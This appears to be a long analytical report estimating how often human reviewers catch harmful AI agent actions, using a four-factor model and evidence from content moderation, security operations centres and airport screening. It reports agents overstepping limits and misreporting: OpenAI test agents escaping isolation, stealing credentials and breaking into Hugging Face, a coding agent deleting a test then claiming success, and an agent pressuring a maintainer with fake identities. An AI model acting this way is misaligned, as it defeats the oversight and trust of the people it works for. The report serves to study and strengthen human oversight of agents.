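Outside companies do much of this work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms whose staff have reviewed posts for Meta. Moderators may spend their shifts looking at violence, child abuse and suicide. Google offers counselling to employees who review such material, both during the job and for a year afterwards, and advises them on how long to spend on it each day. It expects contractors' employers to support their own staff.

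Google's review tools can also show images in black and white, after its researchers found in 2019 that this reduced the emotional impact of violent and extremist material. The finding concerns moderators' wellbeing, but a reviewer might miss details that depend on colour, such as blood. Limits on daily exposure also have a drawback, because they reduce how much reviewers can audit.

Meta and Google describe training and support in their DSA reports, but not hourly quotas or staff turnover, both of which could affect accuracy. A demanding quota rewards quick decisions, as Cigna's monthly scorecards did, and high turnover leaves more cases to people who are still learning the rules. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how many mistakes come from difficult posts and how many from the way companies organise the work. Most reviewers of agent actions will see little distressing material,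 but they may well have quotas.

### Fewer moderators and more AI

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). Two years later it had 41% fewer. According to Social Media Today, Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two 2026 reports. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderators as it introduced more advanced AI. It still plans for people to make the most complex and highest-risk decisions.

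The published results favour AI, but they come from the companies themselves. TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* quotes Meta's claim that in early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer errors. The systems may have found more partly because software can examine far more posts than a team can. The error figure is better evidence of judgement, but it covers only one kind of violation.

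TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. If that accuracy held for the first half of 2026, software would have wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in the EU during that period. The accuracy figure also leaves out harmful videos that the software never acted on.

Automation can also cause many more mistakes at once than a tired moderator working through one queue, because a faulty rule can affect every post it checks. Meta reports that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled its false positives for a brief period.

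After the shift, the prevalence of violating content on Meta's platforms stayed roughly constant in most categories. On Facebook, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events. These figures show no sign of a general collapse in moderation as human staff declined, but they can't show what would have happened if the moderators had stayed.

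At the same time, Meta was changing how it measured the prevalence of harmful content. It had announced in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help estimate it. If the model that labels the sample misses the same kinds of harmful content as the model that removes posts, the reported prevalence could be too low.

Pinterest has used a language model for this labelling in daily production for more than a year, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Before relying on the model for a policy, Pinterest compares its labels with the majority of three human labels, and it keeps checking the model against people afterwards. These checks can reveal the model's systematic errors, unless the human labellers make the same ones.

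## Estimating how well people catch harmful agent actions

A harmful action gets past human review if no monitor reads it, if the monitor reads it but doesn't flag it, if nobody opens the flag in time, or if a reviewer opens the flag and lets the action pass. The share of harm that people catch is therefore the product of four factors:

share caught = c × s × r × h

Here c is the share of harmful actions that fall in monitored traffic, s is the monitor's sensitivity, and r is the share of flagged harmful actions that a person opens in time to limit the damage. The reviewer's sensitivity, h, is the share of harmful actions they open that they block or escalate.

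In a reasonable central case, the share of harmful actions caught is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.31. Of the ten harmful actions a day in the running example, 9.9 fall in monitored traffic, 8.9 are flagged, 4.5 reach a reviewer in time, and reviewers catch 3.1. About seven go through, even though no step fails more than half the time.

### Low, central and high cases

No organisation has published all four factors for its own agents, so the inputs have to come from different settings.

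| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitored (c) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Monitor sensitivity (s) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Flags reviewed in time (r) | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Reviewer sensitivity (h) | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.89 |
| **Share of harm caught** | **3%** | **31%** | **80%** |

In the central case, the monitor's 0.9 matches the 90% of overstepping test cases that OpenAI's reviewing agent denied. Auto mode scored slightly lower, at 83% to 89%. The 0.5 for timely review is based on reports that many SOCs leave nearly half their alerts uninvestigated. SOC analysts using their usual methods caught 66% of real threats in one study and 79% in another, so 0.7 is a fair middle value for reviewers.

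In the low case, 63% of harmful actions get a flag, close to the rate at the research centre NCSA, where seven of 11 successful attacks raised alerts. People open 37% of the flags, the share of alerts that companies in the Ponemon survey investigated. They then stop 14% of the harmful actions they see, the same share as Anthropic's coding testers.

The high case assumes a queue short enough for reviewers to read almost everything promptly. Its reviewer sensitivity comes from the junior analysts who followed a four-stage process, and its monitor catches slightly more than auto mode's cautious first stage, which caught 93% of harmful actions. That stage also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would make the queue too long, so the high case also needs a monitor that flags fewer harmless actions.

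Two figures for whole systems give a rough check on the range. Facebook's researchers once estimated that the company acted on 3% to 5% of hate speech, which is near the low case. Analysts at NCSA could have caught at most 64% of the known attacks from their network alerts, which is between the central and high cases. Neither figure concerns agents, but they suggest that the range is not unreasonably wide.

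Multiplying averages can also mislead if the same actions are hard to catch at every step. Suppose half the harmful actions are obvious and half are subtle, with these rates:

| | Obvious | Subtle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitored | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Monitor sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Flags reviewed in time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
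| Share caught | 74% | 7% | 41% |

The averages are the same as in the central case, but the true share caught is 41% rather than 31%. An organisation that worries mainly about subtle harm would still catch only 7% of it. An estimate for all harm gives little information about the cases that matter most if those cases are also the hardest to recognise.

### Which factor matters most

A 10% relative improvement in any factor raises the share caught by 10%, but the factors differ in how much they can improve and how uncertain they are. The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

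| Factor changed | Range | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitored | 0.9 to 0.99 | 28% to 31% |
| Monitor sensitivity | 0.7 to 0.95 | 24% to 33% |
| Flags reviewed in time | 0.37 to 0.95 | 23% to 59% |
| Reviewer sensitivity | 0.14 to 0.89 | 6% to 40% |

Reviewer sensitivity is the largest source of uncertainty. The high case catches about 24 times as much harm as the low case. Reviewer sensitivity accounts for a factor of 6.4, timely review for 2.6, the monitor for 1.4 and the share of traffic monitored for 1.1.

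In the central case, opening every flag in time would help the most, doubling the share of harmful actions caught from 31% to 62%. Perfect reviewers would raise it to 45%, and a perfect monitor to only 35%. Failing to open flags in time is also the main reason a badly overloaded team misses harmful actions. If ten reviewers open 7% of the flags at random, as in the running example, the share caught falls to 4%.

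The factors also affect one another. If ten reviewers chose flags at random, they would catch about 10% of the harm under auto mode's stricter setting but less than 1% under its cautious setting, because the cautious setting raises about 20 times as many flags.

### Why reviewer sensitivity ranges from 14% to 85%

Anthropic's testers refused about 14% of dangerous commands, while the volunteers who sorted intrusion alarms escalated a median of about 85% of the real ones. Most of the gap probably comes from how willing each group was to refuse or escalate, rather than from the volunteers being much better at recognising danger.

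Signal detection theory can separate the two. In the volunteer group that saw mostly false alarms, the average participant escalated 69% of the real alarms and about 23% of the false ones, judging by the group's overall accuracy. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2, compared with about 0.8 for the testers, assuming they refused 3% of harmless prompts. The thresholds differ much more, at about 0.1 for the volunteers and 1.5 for the testers. If the volunteers had been as reluctant to escalate as the testers were to refuse, they would have caught only about 19% of the real alarms. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the 3% is an assumption.

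Several features of the two tasks could explain the difference in threshold. The volunteers only had to judge alarms, and every item was already marked as suspicious. They also had a written guide, and escalating an alarm had no downside for them. The testers were trying to finish coding work, the dangerous command looked like another routine prompt, and refusing it would have interrupted them. Yan's participants, whose only job was to allow or deny an agent's actions, blocked about 60% of the overreach, a rate between those of the volunteers and the testers.

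An organisation can therefore expect better results from people whose job is to review flags than from users who get a permission prompt during other work. But a low threshold also leads reviewers to escalate more harmless actions. If ten reviewers opened 720 flags a day and escalated harmless ones as often as the volunteers did, they would pass about 165 false alarms a day to senior colleagues.

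Reviewers' threshold could also rise again when few flags are harmful. Real alarms made up at least 14% of the volunteers' queues, compared with 0.1% in the running example. People searching pictures missed about 30% of targets that appeared 1% of the time, which fits the central value of 0.7 for reviewer sensitivity. In the luggage game, players found 27% of the rarest items. With a sensitivity of 0.27, the central case would fall from 31% to 12%. The central case is therefore more plausible for a queue in which at least 1 flag in 100 is harmful.

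For approval prompts, r is 1 because every prompt reaches a person before the action runs. Even if every harmful action triggered a prompt, users who behaved like the testers would stop only 14% of them, less than half the central estimate for a review queue. But they would stop those actions before they ran, whereas reviewers working through a queue may discover a deleted backup too late, which lowers r for the queue.

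### What carries over from SOCs and content moderation

The rarity of harmful actions should affect agent reviewers much as rarity affects other people who search for unusual cases, since the effect appears with pictures, blood cells and emails. Backlogs also grow in the same way whatever the cases contain. Agent reviewers face ambiguous cases too, as SOC analysts and moderators do. A SOC analyst has to know whether a network scan was authorised, a moderator whether an insult was a joke between friends, and an agent reviewer what the user meant by "clean up". These similarities justify using SOC and moderation figures as a starting point, but four differences could move the estimate up or down.

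A moderator can judge many posts at a glance. Reading an agent's whole trajectory should improve a reviewer's judgement (h), but it takes much longer, so the team opens a smaller share of its flags in time (r). If a case takes 20 minutes instead of five, a team that could open half its flags in time can now open only an eighth of them. Raising h from 0.7 to its maximum of 1 would not make up for this. Reading whole trajectories therefore lowers performance for an overloaded team, but probably raises it for a team with a few dozen cases a week.

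**Persuasive explanations.** Agents routinely explain their own work, which intruders rarely do for a SOC, and the explanations can be wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one case, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it could not convert, then told the user it had converted the tests.

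The same agent had mentioned the deleted test in its reasoning. Agents often leave this kind of evidence, which SOC analysts almost never get from an attacker. During an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead. Explanations should therefore lower h when reviewers read only the agent's summary and raise it when they also read the reasoning and the actions. Since busy reviewers tend to rely on summaries, explanations probably lower h overall in a long queue.

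Agents' failures can be correlated, because agents that share a model can fail in the same way at the same time and agents can influence one another. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). With so many agents involved, at least one action will very likely raise a flag. If an incident consists of five harmful actions and people have an independent 31% chance of catching each, they have an 85% chance of catching at least one.

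But the chances aren't independent if a reviewer closes all five flags for the same mistaken reason. In the extreme case, the chance of noticing the incident is still only 31%. Correlation therefore makes large incidents easier to notice but makes a single wrong verdict far more damaging. It can also flood the queue when a quick response matters most, which lowers r.

**Reviewers of agent actions have no settled rules.** Moderators work from detailed written rules, and many SOCs have playbooks, but people who labelled agent actions for risk reached only moderate agreement. Without clear rules, a reviewer may understand exactly what an agent did and still not know whether to stop it, which lowers h. This difference is the easiest of the four to change, and OpenAI is now writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each severity level.

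Together, these differences suggest that the central estimate is somewhat too high for a large queue and perhaps too low for a small queue that experts read in full.

### Small queues at OpenAI and Anthropic

The published figures suggest that the leading companies have chosen small review queues. In March 2026, OpenAI described five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system covered tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. It raised none at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

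That is about seven alerts a day, or one for every 10,000 to 100,000 trajectories. Even if each alert took an hour to investigate, two people could keep up on an average day. The companies' safety and security teams could probably review nearly all the alerts, so r might be close to 1.

Anthropic's queue is similar in size. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, puts it at about 50 trajectories a week after automated filtering. At an hour each, reviewing them would take fewer than two full-time people, assuming six productive hours a day.

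Using filters to shrink the review queue moves the risk of missing harm from r to s. A harmful action may wait behind thousands of false alarms in a large queue, but it may never reach a heavily filtered one. The value of s must therefore account for every filter. If a harmful action had to pass through four automated layers before reaching a person, each layer would need to pass on more than 97% of such actions for s to reach 0.9.

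An organisation can't tell which situation it is in from the number of cases in the queue. The next table compares two companies whose researchers each read 50 trajectories a week and find 40 harmful.

| | Little harm | Much harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful trajectories per week | 45 | 1,000 |
| Harmful trajectories in the queue | 40 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 4% |

Researchers at both companies would think their monitor was excellent, because four out of five cases they reviewed would be real. But at the second company, 960 harmful trajectories a week would never reach them. A queue of 50 also caps what people can catch. The fleet in the running example takes 70 harmful actions a week. If each were in a separate trajectory, people could see at most 71% of them, even with a perfect filter.

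Evidence from outside the queue can help. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they had not. This is a good sign, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If the monitor had flagged all of 20 reported incidents, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. Employees also tend to notice conspicuous behaviour, which should also be easy for a monitor to flag.

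The size of Anthropic's queue is harder to interpret because it was about the same in April. If the company's agents did more work over the following months, the queue's size may depend on how much the researchers can read rather than how much harm there is. Alternatively, the filter may have improved or the agents may have behaved better.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. The main example is that the company's models hacked real websites three times during tests. Anthropic discovered this only when it searched its old records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The example shows that a period with no known incidents can look safe until someone checks the old records, but it doesn't show how often the weekly review misses harm.

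### Early signs that staff saw at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident is a useful test of the estimate because people saw parts of the problem well before the attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

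In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the internal network. Responders correctly traced the activity to a security test in which agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

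A monitor flagged the activity, and people opened the 27 June alert two weeks before the main attack and understood what was happening. The failure was in h, the last step of the formula, and it came from their decision about what to do, not from inattention or a lack of information. A clearer display or a shorter queue would probably not have changed the outcome.

Responders had a second chance on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable. This time, they found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. But the leaders of the response did not know how important the message board was, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

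This response is hard to score as either a catch or a miss. The staff recognised a serious security problem and fixed the fault they had found, but they treated it as a weakness in a server, not as a sign of how the agents would behave when the tests resumed. The formula only covers the steps up to a reviewer escalating a case. Adding a fifth factor, the chance that the organisation then responds adequately, would lower every estimate. If that chance were 0.8, the central case would fall from 31% to 25%.

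*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives with concerns about how the company was monitoring new models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The emails were about monitoring in general, not the message board, but the exchange suggests that better judgement by the on-call staff might not have been enough.

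### Would the 30-minute rule have helped?

OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts after the incident. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the 27 June test continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

This lowers the reviewer's threshold without requiring better judgement, so it is a sensible response to the failure in June. It should also be practical as long as severe alerts are rare. OpenAI's coding monitor raised no alerts at its highest level in five months, so pauses would be infrequent even if most severe alerts were false. Applying the same rule to all 10,010 daily flags in the running example would halt the fleet.

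The rule could have saved time on 19 July. OpenAI received an alert about unusual use of credentials at 12:03. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from one of the company's storage systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If the alert had counted as severe, and OpenAI had taken the full 30 minutes it allows itself to page staff, a pause would have been due by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

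The rule still depends on what counts as a false positive. The responders on 27 June had an innocent-sounding explanation, since the activity came from a test in which agents were supposed to attack computer systems. A responder who counted benign triggers as false positives, as SOC analysts often do, could have closed the June alert within 30 minutes and complied with the rule. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to require responders to show that the agent stayed within its permitted limits, not just identify its task.

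OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company made its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had already seen related activity two weeks before.

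### A maintainer who refused malicious code

Human review worked better in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a computer security challenge by seven models that were allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

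In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

The maintainer was in a much better position than someone approving an agent's commands during other work. Checking outside contributions is part of a maintainer's job, and a proposed change stays out of the project until someone accepts it. The maintainer also didn't need to find the case among thousands of flags. In the formula, r was effectively 1, so the result depended only on h.

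One success is weak evidence about reviewers in general. It is five times as likely if such reviewers catch 70% of malicious proposals as if they catch 14%, but even at 14% they would succeed about once in seven attempts. AISI searched all 122 runs for similar behaviour, so this case was not selected because it ended well.

AISI's staff also responded quickly when a security alert on 28 July pointed to unusual data leaving a test system. They began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious proposal, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's responders had faced a harder judgement on 27 June, because the activity they saw was inside the company's own network and looked like part of the test, whereas AISI's staff found an attempt to change a real public project, which was much more obviously out of bounds.

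Tony Garcia, the chief information and security officer at the financial technology company Infineo, expects overwhelmed reviewers to be a bigger problem for most organisations than deceptive agents. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Garcia describes an AI system that produces dozens of code changes a day. Perhaps 99% of them are fine, and people eventually start approving them just to clear the backlog. This is Garcia's opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the estimate, in which overload can reduce both r and h. Garcia also warns that in a large organisation, an approval from an unfamiliar account may not come from a person, so a second approval adds little unless somebody has verified who gave it.

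AISI credits human judgement and good security practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but says that several cases were close calls that depended on vigilance, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent. Repeated attempts would increase the risk. If a maintainer catches 70% of malicious proposals and the outcomes are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will get through.

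## Choosing and testing what people review

In the central estimate, more harmful actions get through because nobody opens the flag in time than because a reviewer misjudges it. An organisation can reduce losses from late or unopened flags by sending reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases. To measure how often reviewers misjudge harmful actions, it has to test them on cases where it already knows the answer.

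### Sorting actions by the damage they could do

Risk tiers reserve human attention for actions that are serious and hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to build them. One set of rules blocks actions the organisation never wants, another approves low-risk actions automatically, and a person reviews the rest. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway agents use to reach their tools, so that a high-risk action can't run before the check.

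Limiting review to irreversible actions removes most of the load. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from Anthropic's customer traffic. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the fleet in the running example would take 8,000 irreversible actions a day. Having people approve each one would take 667 hours a day at five minutes per action, 11 times the hours ten reviewers have.

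Adding a monitor makes the tier manageable. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 80 false alarms a day on those 8,000 actions. If five of the fleet's ten daily harmful actions were irreversible, reviewers would get about 85 flags a day, including those five, and could spend 42 minutes on each flag.

The 0.8% figure is uncertain despite the large sample, because a model made the judgements and Anthropic often couldn't see what happened after a call. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where developers usually keep old versions of their work. An organisation whose agents send payments or letters would have a much larger top tier.

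Under this arrangement, nobody reviews the five reversible harmful actions. That is acceptable only if someone notices the damage while it can still be undone. A company can restore a corrupted spreadsheet from last week's backup, but if it keeps backups for only a month and finds the error after two months, no good copy remains.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework* warns that the system blocks safe actions if the tiers are too coarse, and that the classifier becomes hard to maintain if they are too fine. For example, a rule that sends every deletion to a person will produce many requests about temporary files, and a list of protected folders will be out of date as soon as somebody creates another folder that needs protection.

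### Harm made of minor steps

A more serious objection is that some harm never reaches the top tier because each step looks minor on its own. An agent might delete a set of backups, which looks recoverable because the original files still exist. Later it deletes the originals, which looks recoverable because the rule assumes there are backups. An agent allowed to give refunds of up to $100 without approval could also give 50 refunds of $90.

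Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation", in which harm comes from many individually reasonable actions with no decisive step. The steps may also be spread over several agents, so even a reviewer who reads one whole trajectory sees only part of the problem. Anthropic's 0.8% figure can miss this kind of harm too, because the company judged each call in isolation.

The gateway can catch some of these cases by adding up the refunds and requesting approval once they pass $1,000, or by checking that a backup exists before treating a deletion as reversible. But running totals work only for quantities that somebody thought to count. For other kinds of gradual harm, the organisation still needs both a random sample of low-tier work and monitors that analyse multiple trajectories together.

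### Reviewing plans and groups

An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists this among the alternatives to approving single actions, along with letting people modify what an agent proposes and redirect it midway. A ten-step plan might replace a hundred prompts, and users push back on plans far more often than on permission prompts. Reid and colleagues treat it as an open question whether approving plans could be a way to govern general-purpose agents, whose possible actions nobody can list in advance.

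A plan describes what the agent intends, which may differ from what its commands do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command rather than its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, and listing the same step in a plan would be no more informative.

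These were reports of problems, so they can't show how often such approvals go wrong. They do suggest that reviewers should see a plain description of what an action will do. "Delete 4,312 files, 12 of which have no other copy" is easier to judge than the command itself. An approved plan also needs limits. If the user agreed to delete temporary files, deleting any other files should trigger a new request.

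Many users have already moved away from approving each step. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. However, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or corrections, so the figures don't show that these users would notice a harmful action.

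Flags can also be grouped, but this saves less work than it seems to. Suppose software sorts the fleet's 10,010 daily flags into about 500 groups of 20, and a reviewer reads two flags from each group before closing it. At five minutes a flag, ten reviewers can close 360 groups a day, or 72% of them. But if the software groups one harmful action with 19 harmless ones, a reviewer who opens that group has only a 10% chance of reading the harmful one. The overall chance of reading it is 72% × 10%, or about 7%, the same as if the team had read 720 flags at random.

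Grouping therefore helps only if the software keeps harmful actions apart from harmless ones. If each harmful action landed in its own group, reviewers would open 72% of them. For deletions, the software would need to group actions by what the agent deleted and whether a copy exists, not just by the command. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search, cluster and summarise trajectories. They also recommend testing the result by giving reviewers a sample of finished work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened.

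### Limits on each reviewer's load

Even well-chosen cases can arrive faster than people can judge them. In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues propose a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, set separately for each risk tier and period. When the load exceeds that limit, the organisation must slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. They suggest tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each case, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch.

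The case for a limit rests partly on simulation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer received all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a guard sent only the 64% of actions it rated riskiest, that share fell to 42%. The paper assumed the decline in reliability rather than measuring it, though Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions.

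A load limit can force an organisation to pause many agents if the monitor is imprecise. Each agent in the running example causes about ten flags a day, and a reviewer can read 72, so one reviewer can support only seven agents. If the organisation kept its ten reviewers and enforced the limit strictly, it would have to pause more than 900 of its 1,000 agents. If only the 85 flags from the top tier counted towards the limit, it wouldn't have to pause any. A load limit makes more sense as protection against surges than as the main way to match agents to reviewers, and it should be set somewhat below full capacity because waits grow steeply as the load approaches capacity.

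Companies have strong reasons not to slow their agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human oversight as "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, and advertises that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The benefit of a pause is also hard to see. A manager who stops 100 agents for a day delays 100 agent-days of work that would have included, on average, one harmful action, probably a minor one.

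A team under this pressure can nominally meet the limit by raising the monitor's threshold until the queue shrinks, or by expecting reviewers to spend two minutes on a case instead of five. It would help to give control of both the limit and the threshold to someone who isn't responsible for the agents' output, but the organisation would still need to know whether reviewers were catching anything.

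### Artificial threats in airport baggage

Airports have long tested screeners with seeded cases. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

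TIP is used to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measure how many threats they catch. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

The largest study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analysed about 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. Reaching 0.8, the minimum usually advised before a score has consequences for someone's job, took an average of 214 images, and reaching 0.9 took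 481.

Auditors also tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners in nearly 1,200 covert tests. The screeners found 79% of the items, and screeners with higher TIP scores did better.

Seeded images can be too easy to spot, though. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 seeded images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of seeded threats, and the researchers expect they would catch a smaller share of real ones.

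Neither study compared screeners with and without TIP, so neither shows how much TIP improves detection. Some experimental evidence suggests that more frequent threats improve detection. In Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, people watching simulated surveillance video missed about 45% of threats when there were only two in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent.

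### Seeded cases for agent review

For agents, the organisation would put a fake request or flag into the queue in the usual format, with an accompanying trajectory. The harness must block the action even if the reviewer approves it. The system reveals the test after the decision, so that a reviewer who caught it doesn't start a real investigation and one who missed it learns from the mistake.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with constructed failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. For historical cases, experts first take plenty of time to determine the right answer, and the organisation then compares it with reviewers' decisions under their normal workload.

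Realistic test cases may be harder to create than at an airport. A reviewer can look up the agent, the project and the user, and could tell that a case was a test if it had no history elsewhere in the company's systems. Replaying a past incident in a copy of a real project would avoid this but would take more preparation.

The number of cases needed to estimate a reviewer's sensitivity, h, to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence is approximately:

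n = 1.96² × h × (1 − h) / 0.1²

| True sensitivity | Cases for ±10 points | Cases for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 |

Since nobody knows the sensitivity beforehand, 97 seeded cases is the safe choice. If each reviewer's 72 daily cases include two seeded ones, about the same share as at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, it takes almost ten weeks to measure one person. The ten reviewers together see that many in a week, so the organisation can learn the team's average much sooner. If the seeded cases are easier than real ones, the estimate will be too high however many are used.

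Seeding also makes harmful actions appear less rare. In the running example, a reviewer reading random flags sees a real harmful action about once every 14 working days. Adding two seeded cases a day raises the share of harmful cases in the queue from 0.1% to 2.9%, and the reviewer reads less than 3% fewer real flags. Sensitivity was 27% for the rarest items in the luggage game, and the central estimate is 70%. If seeding raised sensitivity from 27% to 70%, the team would catch 0.48 harmful actions a day instead of 0.19. Nobody has shown a gain of that size for agent review, but even a 3% relative improvement would make up for the lost reading time.

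The larger drawback of seeding is probably false escalations. When targets are rare, people catch a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes, so seeding should raise both rates. In the earlier example, where reviewers have a d′ of 2, if seeding lowered the criterion from 1 to 0, the share of harmful actions caught would rise from 50% to 84%, but the number of harmless flags the ten reviewers wrongly escalate would rise from 16 to about 111 a day. Very heavy seeding would make this worse. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier quotes research in which false alarms rose when 98% of simulated bags contained a target.

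Seeding changes reviewers' behaviour, so the sensitivity it measures applies to queues that contain seeded cases. An organisation that tests its staff for a month and then stops can't assume they will keep catching as many problems. It could measure sensitivity without changing behaviour much by giving a few seeded cases to each of many people, as Anthropic did with its coding testers.

### Breaks and rotation

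Airport screeners usually change positions about every 20 minutes, and EU rules cap continuous viewing of X-ray images at 20 minutes. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, point out that the limit is a precaution and lacks clear evidence. They had screeners do an hour of simulated screening, some without stopping and some with ten-minute breaks. Performance didn't fall in either group, though the breaks reduced distress.

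Evidence from cancer screening supports this. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the mammograms of more than a million women, fewer than 1% of whom had a cancer that screening found. The share of cancers that experts caught didn't change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. They also became faster, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. But a Norwegian study described in the paper found a small decline in cancers detected, about 5% over the first 100 cases.

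Results from busy checkpoints are less reassuring. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, used 642,035 seeded images and found that screeners caught fewer threats as a session went on, especially when they had more bags to check per minute. *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the research centre CASRA, describes an earlier field study in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes of high workload, at first by 2%.

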